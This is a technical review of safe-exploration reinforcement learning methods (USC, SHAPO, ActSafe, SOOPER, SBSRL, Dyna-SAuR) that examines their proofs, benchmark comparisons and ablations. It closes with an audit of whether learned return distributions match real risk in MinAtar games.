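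The uncertainty score compares a sample only with the other 63 samples in its batch, not with everything the agent has experienced, so a situation the agent has met a thousand times can look unfamiliar if it appears only once in the batch.

USC also has a refinement step, which picks the most uncertain samples and trains the critic to predict an average of the costs of similar samples, weighted toward the closest ones. This makes the predictions smoother but adds no new observations. The average could hide a small hazard that lies between two safe places. Finally, when the predicted cost of an action is above 0.3, the agent generates random variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

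### Where the 40% comes from

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks with five runs per method. A car had to reach a goal or press a button among hazards, a robot arm had to reach a point without moving too fast, and a running robot had to obey a speed limit. Each method built on DDPG, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode over training, with reward first.

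| Task (cost budget) | DDPG | Safety critic | Conservative critic | USC without refinement | USC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.56 / 1.06 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.74 / 5.53 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.31 / 6.37 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
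| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.49 / 8.02 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 0.55 / 3.34 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 6.64 / 0.62 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The abstract says that USC reduces safety violations by about 40%, while the introduction says "up to 40%". The shorter version that Bethell and colleagues published in 2026 says about 40%. The results section uses the figure for CarButton1, where USC's cost was 37% lower than DDPG's. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline:

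| Task | USC's cost relative to DDPG | Relative to the safety critic | Relative to the conservative critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarGoal1 | −9% | −6% | −7% |
| CarGoal2 | −6% | −11% | −4% |
| CarButton1 | −37% | +1% | +8% |
| CarButton2 | −39% | +56% | −3% |
| FetchReach | −61% | +1% | −18% |
| HalfCheetah | −99% | −38% | −93% |

The reductions in the first column average 42%, so "about 40%" is accurate for a comparison with an algorithm that is not designed to be safe. "Up to 40%" is wrong because two of the reductions are larger. Neither phrase applies to the comparison with the conservative critic that USC was designed to replace. On the four car tasks, that difference ranges from a 7% reduction to an 8% increase, which is too small to establish with five runs.

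USC compares better when reward is considered alongside cost. On both button tasks, it earned more reward than the conservative critic at a similar cost. The ordinary safety critic had a much lower cost on CarButton2 but earned less than a third of USC's reward. These results fit the paper's argument that USC avoids unnecessary caution, which is a different claim from a 40% reduction in violations.

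The two goal tasks are a weak test of safety, because DDPG, which does nothing to limit cost, was within about 7% of the budget on them. USC's average training cost exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks. The 2026 version also leaves out three baselines, including a Lagrangian method with PID control that had lower costs than USC on three of the car tasks, though with much lower rewards.

Bethell and colleagues tested the final policies in ten runs per task. USC's average cost was lower than the conservative critic's on CarGoal1 (0.7 against 2.0) and CarGoal2 (20.3 against 27.0), higher on CarButton1 (15.9 against 7.9), and similar on CarButton2 (13.6 against 14.1). The reported spread of USC's cost was larger than its average on all four tasks. USC completed the task in every run, while the conservative critic succeeded in 70% and 80% of runs on the button tasks. The Lagrangian method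 with PID control had a final cost of zero on both button tasks, but it never pressed the button.

These final costs can't be compared directly with the training costs or the budgets. During training, each contact with a hazard added 0.2 to the cost. The final averages over ten runs for the car tasks are all exact multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each contact added 1 to the final cost.

The version without refinement keeps the uncertainty weight, so it doesn't show what the weight contributes. The closest test of the weight's effect is to compare that version with the conservative critic. On all four car tasks, the version without refinement had a 3% to 24% higher cost than the conservative critic and an equal or higher reward. The weight seems to have made the agent take more risks on these tasks, and refinement then reduced the cost again. But USC also chooses its alternative actions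 differently from the conservative critic, so the uncertainty term is not the only difference between them.

### SHAPO: caution about the policy itself

USC estimates the critic's uncertainty, whereas *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy network. If a tiny change to the network's parameters would make the policy much worse, *SHAPO* treats this as a sign that the data do not support the policy well.

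SHAPO, short for Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization, modifies how an existing algorithm such as TRPO updates the policy. It first calculates the gradient *g* of the objective *L*, which combines reward with the price of cost. It then moves the parameters θ a short distance in the direction that makes the objective worse, calculates a new gradient there, and uses this gradient to update the original parameters:

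$$\epsilon = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g, \qquad \tilde g = \nabla L(\theta+\epsilon), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta_{\text{up}}}{\tilde g^{\top}F^{-1}\tilde g}}\;F^{-1}\tilde g .$$

The Fisher matrix *F* measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to each change in the parameters. δ limits how far the temporary, worse policy can differ from the current one, and δ_up limits the real update. If δ is zero, the temporary policy equals the current one and the update reduces to the ordinary one.

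Mani and colleagues use a simple policy that chooses actions from a bell-shaped distribution to show that SHAPO learns more than an ordinary update from rare actions that turn out badly, and less from rare actions that turn out well. If an action three standard deviations from the mean turns out much worse than average, with a score of −10, an ordinary update pushes the policy away from it with a strength of 30. With δ = 0.005, SHAPO pushes with a strength of 38.9. If the same action has a score of +10, SHAPO pulls the policy towards it with a strength of only 22.8. Actions one standard deviation from the mean have almost the same effect as under an ordinary update.

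In the experiments, δ was most often set to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the value in this simple example. In the example, that setting strengthens the response to the rare bad action by only about 4%. A full policy network may respond differently because each update combines many actions and states.

### Does SHAPO measure uncertainty?

The link to epistemic uncertainty comes from a theorem. Suppose the uncertainty about the parameters follows a normal distribution with covariance $F^{-1}/n$, where *n* is the number of independent samples behind them. To first order, the temporary policy is then the most plausible one whose performance falls at or below a chosen percentile. If $z_\alpha$ is the point on the standard normal curve for that percentile, then

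$$\delta = \frac{z_\alpha^2}{2n}.$$

With δ fixed at 0.0001, this formula gives the 33rd percentile after 1,000 independent samples and the 8th after 10,000. After 100,000, only about four cases in a million would be worse than the percentile it gives. The agent becomes more pessimistic as it collects data, although its epistemic uncertainty should be shrinking.

The agent is least cautious early in training, when it knows least. Mani and colleagues consider this desirable because strong pessimism at that stage would suppress exploration. They also point out that consecutive steps are correlated, so there are far fewer independent samples than steps. Both points are reasonable, but the agent is still least cautious at the stage when many safe exploration methods focus most on preventing harm.

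A version that holds the percentile fixed and lets δ shrink as data accumulate also outperformed the ordinary algorithm. On one task, it did well with both the 1st and the 40th percentile. If such different levels of pessimism work, the benefit may not depend on estimating the amount of uncertainty correctly.

### Fewer failures, with the baseline held fixed

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four constrained algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO with PID control. They trained for 10 million steps on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 10. They also trained for 5 million steps on two other tasks, in which a four-legged robot or a two-legged walker had to run without falling. Each result is an average over five seeds.

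The paper measures safety during training, not on the final policy, using the cost rate for Safety Gym and the total number of falls for the running robots. It plots reward against harm but gives no table of values. In these plots, SHAPO improved reward, safety or both for every baseline it was added to. It also reduced the upper tail of the cost distribution. For the two-legged walker, it reduced the cost at the 80th percentile but not at the 95th, where the cost stayed near one, so falls remained fairly common.

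The comparison is well designed because each algorithm serves as its own baseline, with the same settings and the same number of steps. In a separate test, applying SHAPO's change only to the policy clearly improved safety, while a similar change to the critic alone did not help and could even increase cost. Mani and colleagues also varied the initial Lagrange multiplier, which sets the starting penalty on cost. SHAPO improved the balance between reward and harm at every starting value they tried, so the gain wasn't just due to a poorly chosen multiplier.

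These tests show that the modified policy update helps, but not that it helps because it tracks uncertainty. The update responds to any outcome worse than average, whether harmful or merely unrewarding. SHAPO also improved ordinary PPO on the same two running robots when there was no cost signal, because falling ended the episode and cut off future reward. It helped little with a robot that could not fall. SHAPO's benefit may therefore come from giving more weight to rare bad outcomes, as RACER's partly did.

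### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A method trained on recorded accidents should make fewer mistakes than one that must encounter them during training, so every method in a comparison should receive the same prior data. RACER's safety-critic baseline lacked the recorded failures it was designed to use, while SEVI and its closest baselines shared the same fallback policy. A starting policy raises the same issue, because an agent that begins with safe behaviour may avoid the early violations that a Lagrangian method needs to set its penalty weight.

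The starting policy can also affect the final result. Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy without a constraint for half the allowed steps, then continued training it with each safe algorithm. With the robot arm, all the algorithms except FOCOPS ended over the budget. With the two-legged walker, starting from this policy improved performance. If only one algorithm had started from it, the comparison would have measured the effect of the starting policy as well as that of the algorithm.

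Tuning alone can change how methods rank. In the tuning experiments on the block-pushing task, FOCOPS had a reward of about 50, and the three PPO-based methods had between 25 and 34. Reducing a standard PPO setting that limits how much each update can change the policy raised all three to about 81, while their costs stayed close to the budget. Tuning also improved FOCOPS, to 71 in a longer experiment, but it no longer came first. These experiments used only three seeds, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

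A new method usually gets more tuning than its baselines because its designers want it to work. Mani and colleagues kept the baselines' published settings and tuned only the two settings that SHAPO adds. This keeps SHAPO from benefiting from better values for the other settings, but SHAPO still gets more tuning attempts than the baselines. A stricter test would use the same number of training runs to tune each method.

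Researchers should also give every method the same cost budget, and preferably test several budgets. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOLag lost more reward when its budget was cut from 25 to 15 than it gained when the budget was raised from 25 to 35. *SB-TRPO* (2025) gave all ten of its constrained baselines a budget of zero. Many such algorithms work poorly with a budget near zero, as Zhang and colleagues argued, so a method designed for zero cost has an advantage in that test and would need to be compared at a larger budget too.

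Algorithms trained for the same number of steps have the same opportunity to cause harm, but they don't necessarily do the same amount of learning. Some use each observation once, while others store observations and learn from them repeatedly. In CRAX, one algorithm that stores observations reused each one 16 times on average. USC took twice as long to train as its baselines on the two goal tasks, and about 1.7 times as long on the two button tasks. Extra computation is often worthwhile if it prevents accidents, but a paper should report it so that readers can judge whether a baseline with the same computing time might have done as well.

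Even when all of this is equal, a lower cost doesn't show that uncertainty was responsible. Showing that requires an ablation that changes only the uncertainty term. For USC, researchers could replace the weight *w* with a constant equal to its average, which would keep total caution about the same but spread it evenly. They could also shuffle the weights among the samples in each batch. If USC still had a lower cost or a higher reward than both versions, the benefit would have to come from being cautious in the right places. Neither RACER's ablation nor SEVI's isolated the uncertainty term this way, though Kahn and colleagues' drone test, which also used constants, came closer.

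## Planning with a learned model that assumes the worst about safety

USC and SHAPO change how an agent learns from harm it has already encountered. An agent that has learned a model of its environment can instead test a new policy in the model first, and run it for real only if the predicted cost is low enough. But the model is least reliable where the agent has little data, and new policies often lead there. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL therefore judge a policy's safety using the worst model that still fits the data. All three come mainly from the same researchers at ETH Zurich, and each has a proof that the agent keeps its expected cost within the budget from the first episode. The versions that learned from camera images or drove a real car replace several parts of those proofs with approximations.

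### The worst model that fits the data

In all three methods, the next state is an unknown function *f* of the current state and action, plus random noise. After *n* episodes, the agent has an estimate μₙ of this function and a standard deviation σₙ, which measures epistemic uncertainty and shrinks as data come in. A model counts as plausible if it stays within βₙ standard deviations of the estimate everywhere. If $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of plausible models and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy π when *f* is the truth, the agent may run π only if

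$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi,f) \le d .$$

Suppose a car's model predicts that it will stop 1.0 metre after braking, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and there is a wall 1.1 metres ahead. If the agent counts any distance within β = 2 standard deviations as plausible, the car could take between 0.8 and 1.2 metres to stop, so the agent rejects the plan even though the average prediction is safe. If data from gentler braking elsewhere reduces the standard deviation to 0.04 metres, the worst plausible distance falls to 1.08 metres and the same plan passes. The agent therefore has a reason to gather data even when doing so brings no reward, but it uses only policies that already pass the test to gather it.

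The maximum is hard to compute because there are infinitely many plausible models, and each candidate policy has its own worst one. The three methods differ mainly in how they get around this.

### ActSafe: explore first, earn reward later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) begins with a set of policies known to be safe. In its theoretical version, a new policy joins the set if its actions are so close to those of a policy already there that the difference cannot push the worst-case cost over the budget. If the budget is 25 and a known policy has a worst-case cost of 20, any policy that could add at most 5 qualifies. If more data lower that worst case to 15, policies that could add up to 10 also qualify. SafeOpt's safe set grows in much the same way, but it contains settings instead of policies.

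For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the reward. It picks the safe policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\big\|\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the current safe set. Only then does it start to maximize reward. An agent that went for reward from the start could get stuck, because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set and the most rewarding safe policies may not produce the data needed to reach it.

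The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. After enough exploration, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one it could have reached safely. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length *T*, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for episodes of 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore shows that exploration eventually ends, but the bound is too large to help choose how long to explore.

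The first tests of ActSafe used Gaussian processes, which are close to the theory. A pendulum had to swing upright without exceeding a speed limit, and a cart had to swing up a pole without straying too far along its track. Each agent explored for ten episodes before it planned for the task. ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring, unlike a version that planned with the average model and OPAX, a similar explorer that ignores safety. This caution left ActSafe with a lower final reward than either. The comparison with the average-model version is a clean ablation because the two agents differ only in whether uncertainty counts towards the predicted cost.

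For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Instead of searching for the worst model, it adds λ times the networks' disagreement to the cost of every predicted step. For a large enough λ, this penalized cost is at least as high as the worst-case cost, but As and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune. Over ten seeds, ActSafe exceeded the budget far less than CPO and two other methods that learn a model, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag. Its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's.

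Every method in this test first had 200,000 steps to collect data without having to be safe. That is 4% of the 5 million training steps, but 200 full episodes would be a lot of unsupervised driving for a real robot. Giving every method the same period makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures safety after the agent has already been in many dangerous situations.

Pessimism wasn't enough to keep ActSafe within the budget in these larger tests. The planner also uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. When the researchers replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method but kept the pessimism, the agent exceeded the budget during training. This fits the earlier account of Lagrange multipliers, which rise only after the cost exceeds the budget. Some of ActSafe's advantage over its baselines may therefore come from the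 barrier.

In one case, staying safe also made exploration more efficient. On a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe had learned enough to solve the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that OPAX spent much of its time on states that a safe policy would never visit.

### SOOPER: a cautious policy in reserve

ActSafe decides before an episode whether a policy is safe. SOOPER (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) checks at every step and can switch to a fallback policy during the episode. This fallback, called the prior policy, is a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data. It doesn't have to be good at the task.

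When the learning policy proposes an action *a* in state *s*, the agent predicts what would happen if it took that action and then followed the prior policy, written π̂, for the rest of the episode:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big].$$

The prediction uses the average model, and the penalty λ‖σₙ‖ makes up for the errors that model might contain. The agent then adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode:

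$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c_k + \gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

If Φ is below the budget *d*, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Take a budget of 10 and γ = 0.99, and look at step 50, where γ⁵⁰ is 0.605. The model predicts a future cost of 5 in each of these cases:

| Situation | Cost so far | Uncertainty penalty | Φ | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
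| Familiar ground | 4 | 3 | 4 + 0.605 × 8 = 8.84 | learning policy |
| Unfamiliar ground | 4 | 6 | 4 + 0.605 × 11 = 10.66 | prior policy |
| Familiar ground after a costly start | 6 | 3 | 6 + 0.605 × 8 = 10.84 | prior policy |

Without the penalty, Φ would be 7.03 in the first two cases and 9.03 in the third, so the learning policy would act every time.

SEVI, the robot arm's safety mechanism, checked only the proposed action, not whether its fallback policy could handle what followed. In SOOPER, *Q* is the predicted cost of falling back, so the agent takes a risk only while falling back afterwards is predicted to stay within the budget. The penalty also covers the whole predicted path, so an action in a familiar place can fail the check because it leads somewhere unfamiliar ten steps later.

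SOOPER trains its learning policy in the model, where mistakes do no harm. An imagined episode ends as soon as the check would fail, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 40 and a route worth 60 passes the check, the agent learns to take the route. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that involves only reward. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, based on the same σₙ that counts as a cost in the check. Since the agent pursues reward and information together, it has no separate exploration phase like ActSafe's.

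### What SOOPER's theorem promises

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the budget in every episode. It assumes Gaussian noise and known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change. It also requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which SafeOpt's users could not determine. The model must be calibrated, meaning here that the true dynamics stay inside the plausible set throughout training. The prior policy must also meet the budget in every model that is plausible at the start.

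A second theorem bounds regret, the total shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy. The bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's reward and doesn't limit how little reward earlier policies earn.

The proof also supplies a formula for the penalty weight:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

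where $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost of a step, $d_s$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C$ = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 3 and noise of 0.1, the weight is 8,910. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add 8.9 to the predicted cost of a step whose true cost can't exceed 1. An agent this pessimistic would hardly ever let its learning policy act. When Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on a cart-and-pole task, larger values kept the cost more reliably within the budget and smaller ones gave more reward.

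Discounting weakens the check late in an episode. At step 500, γ⁵⁰⁰ is 0.0066. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted future cost is 100, which adds only 0.66 to Φ. The rule as written therefore lets the agent do almost anything unless it has nearly used up its budget or the uncertainty penalty is very large. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds discounted cost and so gives late accidents little weight, but few users would want an agent to behave this way. The tests measured undiscounted cost, which is never lower than discounted cost, so keeping it within the same budget is a stricter standard than the theorem guarantees.

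### SOOPER against SAILR and two constrained learners

The most informative baseline is SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), which uses a similar handover. SAILR compares the estimated risk of the proposed action with the risk of letting a backup policy act instead. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a threshold, the backup policy takes over, and the learning policy is trained as if the episode had ended with a penalty of −1. The learned policy is then almost as safe as the backup policy, even without the intervention mechanism.

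The price is a possible loss of reward, which Wagener and colleagues bound by

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon .$$

Here *V* is the expected discounted reward, π* is the policy used for comparison, π̂ is now the learned policy, and *P*(π*) is the probability that the mechanism would interrupt π*. The error ε measures how far the learning algorithm is from solving its modified problem. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100. If the mechanism would interrupt the best safe policy 10% of the time, the bound allows a loss of 20. At 50% it allows a loss of 100 and is uninformative. SOOPER addresses this by intervening less as the model improves, and its regret theorem depends on this.

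Wendl and colleagues also compared SOOPER with CRPO, one of the algorithms in CRAX, and with Primal-Dual, a Lagrangian method. Neither guarantees safety during learning, but an engineer would probably try them first. All the methods started from the same prior policy and were trained on a version of the task with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length, before learning continued on the true version. For a simulated race car, the altered version left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

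The researchers tested each method on five such tasks, with five seeds per method. They estimated each policy's cost by averaging over 128 trajectories, and reported the largest estimate during training. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, it improved on the prior policy about as much as, or more than, any baseline that also stayed within the budget.

The largest estimate reflects the worst policy of the run, but each estimate is an average over 128 trajectories. If one trajectory has a cost of 1,000 and the others have none, the estimate is 7.8, well within a budget of 25.

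When Wendl and colleagues combined SOOPER's switching rule with CRPO, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward than with SOOPER. The switching rule can therefore keep a different learner safe, but much of SOOPER's reward comes from how it trains its policy. In another test, they let imagined episodes continue past the switch, and the agent kept proposing actions that the rule rejected, because nothing in its training discouraged them.

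Another test compared two kinds of fallback on a navigation task with a goal half the usual size. SOOPER fell back on a policy trained with the larger goal, and a version of SAILR fell back on braking. Both learning policies started from the same trained policy. Braking kept the robot safe but slowed its learning, because a stopped robot collects no data about the way to the goal. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from the prior policy's earlier training.

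The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in its motors and in the cameras tracking it. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch counted for less than a crash. Over five training runs, SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator, roughly doubled its reward, and kept the average cost within the constraint throughout. In a second experiment, a prior policy trained on 25,000 steps of real driving also worked. The experiments tested no other learning method on the car, so they show that SOOPER can work on real hardware but not that it was safer than an alternative.

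### SBSRL: the budget must hold in every sampled model

A penalty can be far too large or too small, as SOOPER's weight of 8,910 suggests. Vignola and colleagues' sampling method, SBSRL, avoids using a penalty by drawing *M* plausible models and requiring the policy to meet the budget in each of them. Applied to the five crash predictions from the first section, this rule would use the highest, 0.40, and reject the action.

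The proof works if at least one sampled model is nearly identical to the real environment. A policy that is safe in all the models is then safe in that one, and so almost safe in reality. A small reduction of the budget covers the remaining difference. The number of models needed is

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\Big(1-\exp\!\big(-d_x\big(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\big)\big)\Big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, *B* bounds the RKHS norm, and φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ gets smaller. Even if φ were zero, a system with four state variables would need about 13,700 models for *B* = 2 and δ = 0.01, and about 300 million for *B* = 3.

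φ is far from zero. The reduction of the budget is $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step. With $d_x = 4$, episodes of 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the reduction is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. For the reduction to be only 1 unit, one sampled model would have to match the real dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. The experiments used 30 models with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks.

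In practice, SBSRL nevertheless met the constraint in every episode of the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks over five seeds, while a version that checked only the average model violated it on both. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task in fewer episodes than ActSafe. The researchers attribute this to SBSRL's minimum information requirement, which lets the agent pursue reward whenever doing so is informative enough. The requirement made little difference in the first episode because the most rewarding policy already met it.

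The researchers also compared three ways of sampling the models. The one that follows the proof most closely produced no violations. The second, which draws fresh randomness at every step, needs less computation but isn't covered by the proof. It also produced no violations, and the researchers used it in their main tests. The third, which samples new models after each update, had small violations on the cart-and-pole task.

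SBSRL's hardware test used a similar race-car task and included a comparison that SOOPER's lacked. It compared two versions of the agent that differed only in how they treated the networks' disagreement. One had to meet the budget according to all five networks, the other only according to their average. Both started from the same 25,000 steps of real driving, recorded with a safe but mediocre policy. Over three training runs of 75 episodes, the first version improved on the starting policy's reward and stayed within the budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The version that used the average incurred higher costs. There were only three runs, but the result agrees with the simulations.

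These ablations support the use of uncertainty more strongly than those for USC or SHAPO, but they lack a control like Kahn and colleagues' constants. An agent that used the average prediction with a budget of 10 instead of 15 might have been just as safe.

In five further simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with SOOPER and with an ordinary planner without pessimism about safety. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the safe alternatives. Each task had 25 runs, five from each of five starting models. Runs that share a starting model are not independent, but even if all 25 were, a record with no violations would still be compatible with up to 11% of runs exceeding the budget.

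### Dyna-SAuR: avoiding failure and ignorance alike

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) treats entering a region where the learned model is uncertain as a kind of failure. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter inside that model. The filter gets a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and that the model is confident about. Any other step brings a large penalty and ends the imagined episode. When the control policy proposes an unacceptable action, the filter replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker, with ten seeds each, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods, and at most one per seed on the cart. These counts exclude any failures while a noisy controller collected the initial data without safety constraints, which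 took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The baselines that couldn't use recorded data got the same number of uncounted practice steps, so the comparison is fair, but a real walker might not survive 4 million steps of preparation. The ablations changed the filter's design but kept the uncertainty condition, so they don't show how many failures it prevented.

### Calibrated in the proof, an ensemble in practice

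The proofs and the large-scale tests describe rather different agents:

| Method | What the proof uses | What the large-scale tests used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ActSafe | a calibrated Gaussian process, the worst plausible model, and a set of policies known to be safe | an ensemble, a tuned penalty, and 200,000 steps of initial data |
| SOOPER | a calibrated model, a penalty weight from a formula, and a prior policy that is safe in every plausible model | an ensemble, an adjustable penalty weight, and a prior policy from a simulator or recorded data |
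| SBSRL | a Gaussian process and enough sampled models for one to be almost exact | five networks and recorded data |

Vignola and colleagues write that their neural-network version "does not inherit the GP theorems", where GP stands for Gaussian process. The ActSafe and SOOPER papers point to methods for recalibrating a network's uncertainty after training, which adjust it until it matches the errors on held-out data. Those data usually come from places the agent has already visited, so the adjustment may not carry over to the places where pessimism matters most.

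Even if the true cost of a policy were like one more draw from the same distribution as the predictions of an ensemble of five networks, it would be higher than all five predictions in one case out of six. With 30 networks, this would happen in one case out of 31. Planning makes underestimates more likely, because the agent searches through many policies for one that every network predicts is safe, and this search favours policies whose danger all the networks underestimate. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, in which case adding more of them doesn't help. When Vignola and colleagues increased the size of the ensemble on a cart-and-pole task, the agent kept further from the limit and lost a little reward, but five networks had already been enough to keep it safe there.

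The safe start is also less certain in practice than in the proofs. SOOPER's prior policies for the simulated tasks were trained on many randomized versions of a simulator, with a penalty wherever the versions disagreed about what would happen next. This works if reality resembles one of the versions. To test this assumption, Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The prior policies had not been trained with any disturbances, but SOOPER still met the constraint on all five tasks. They attribute this to the caution of the prior policies, so SOOPER might not have met the constraint with a less cautious one.

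SOOPER depends less than the other two on solving its planning problem well. ActSafe and SBSRL prove that the policy is safe if the planner finds one that meets the constraint, and a planner built from neural networks may fail to find one. SOOPER can let a badly trained policy act because it checks every step. But the check relies on *Q*, which is the output of a network trained on the model's predictions. If *Q* is too low, the prior policy takes over too late.

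Eisele and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether uncertainty estimates show where a model is accurate. They took the models from the first five rounds of one training run on the cart-and-pole task and compared their predictions with the simulator's true behaviour on two grids of 6,561 states, with 32 actions in each state. Wherever a model's predictions were classed as certain, the error after one step was below 0.01. The models were also accurate over a considerably larger region than the one classed as certain, so the uncertainty estimates were too cautious. However, the filter relies on predictions about 100 steps ahead, and small one-step errors can add up. A grid can also cover a useful part of the cart's states because the cart has only four state variables, whereas the walker has 17 and the race car's networks took 45 inputs.

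## An audit of whether learned uncertainty matches real risk

Eisele and colleagues could check their model's predictions because a simulator supplied the true next state. Predictions of risk can be checked the same way. Some agents, like RACER, choose actions by the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the return distributions they have learned. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested whether actions that look riskier in such distributions really are riskier, by restarting small video games thousands of times from the same moment and recording what happened. Where the agents predicted the largest differences in risk, the real differences were usually much smaller or absent.

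### When two actions trade off risk

If one action does better than another in good and bad cases alike, a cautious agent and an agent that maximizes the average will both choose it. They can disagree only if one action is better in some cases and worse in others. To find such situations, Prasad uses the excess Wasserstein gap. Each action's predicted distribution consists of *N* possible returns, sorted from worst to best. If θᵢ(*a*) is the *i*-th return for action *a* and μ(*a*) is the mean, the gap between two actions is

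$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\theta_i(a_1)-\theta_i(a_2)\big| \;-\; \big|\mu(a_1)-\mu(a_2)\big| .$$

The first term is the Wasserstein distance, the average difference between the two sorted lists. The second is the part of that distance that a difference in means explains. Suppose each action has two equally likely returns:

| Action | Bad case | Good case | Mean | Distance from A | Difference in means | Gap |
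| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| B | 6 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

B beats A in both cases, so the gap is zero and every sensible measure of risk ranks B above A. C has a higher mean than A but a worse bad case, so an agent that maximizes the mean picks C, while one that judges by the worst half of outcomes picks A. A positive gap therefore means that the choice depends on how cautious the agent is.

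### Two thousand futures for each action

Prasad trained agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using three algorithms that represent the distribution of returns differently. QR-DQN predicts 51 quantiles of the return, C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns, and IQN learns a function that gives the return at any chosen quantile. Prasad ran QR-DQN five times and the other two algorithms three times each on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, for a total of 33 runs.

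For each trained agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states and ranked them by the gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means. The audit covered 49 states per run from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Someone looking for risky decisions would examine these 14 first.

The simulator then restarted from saved copies of each state. For each of the two actions, it ran 2,000 rollouts in which the agent took that action and then followed its usual policy. The games involve chance, because enemies appear at random and the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. The rollouts therefore show the true distribution of returns, apart from sampling error.

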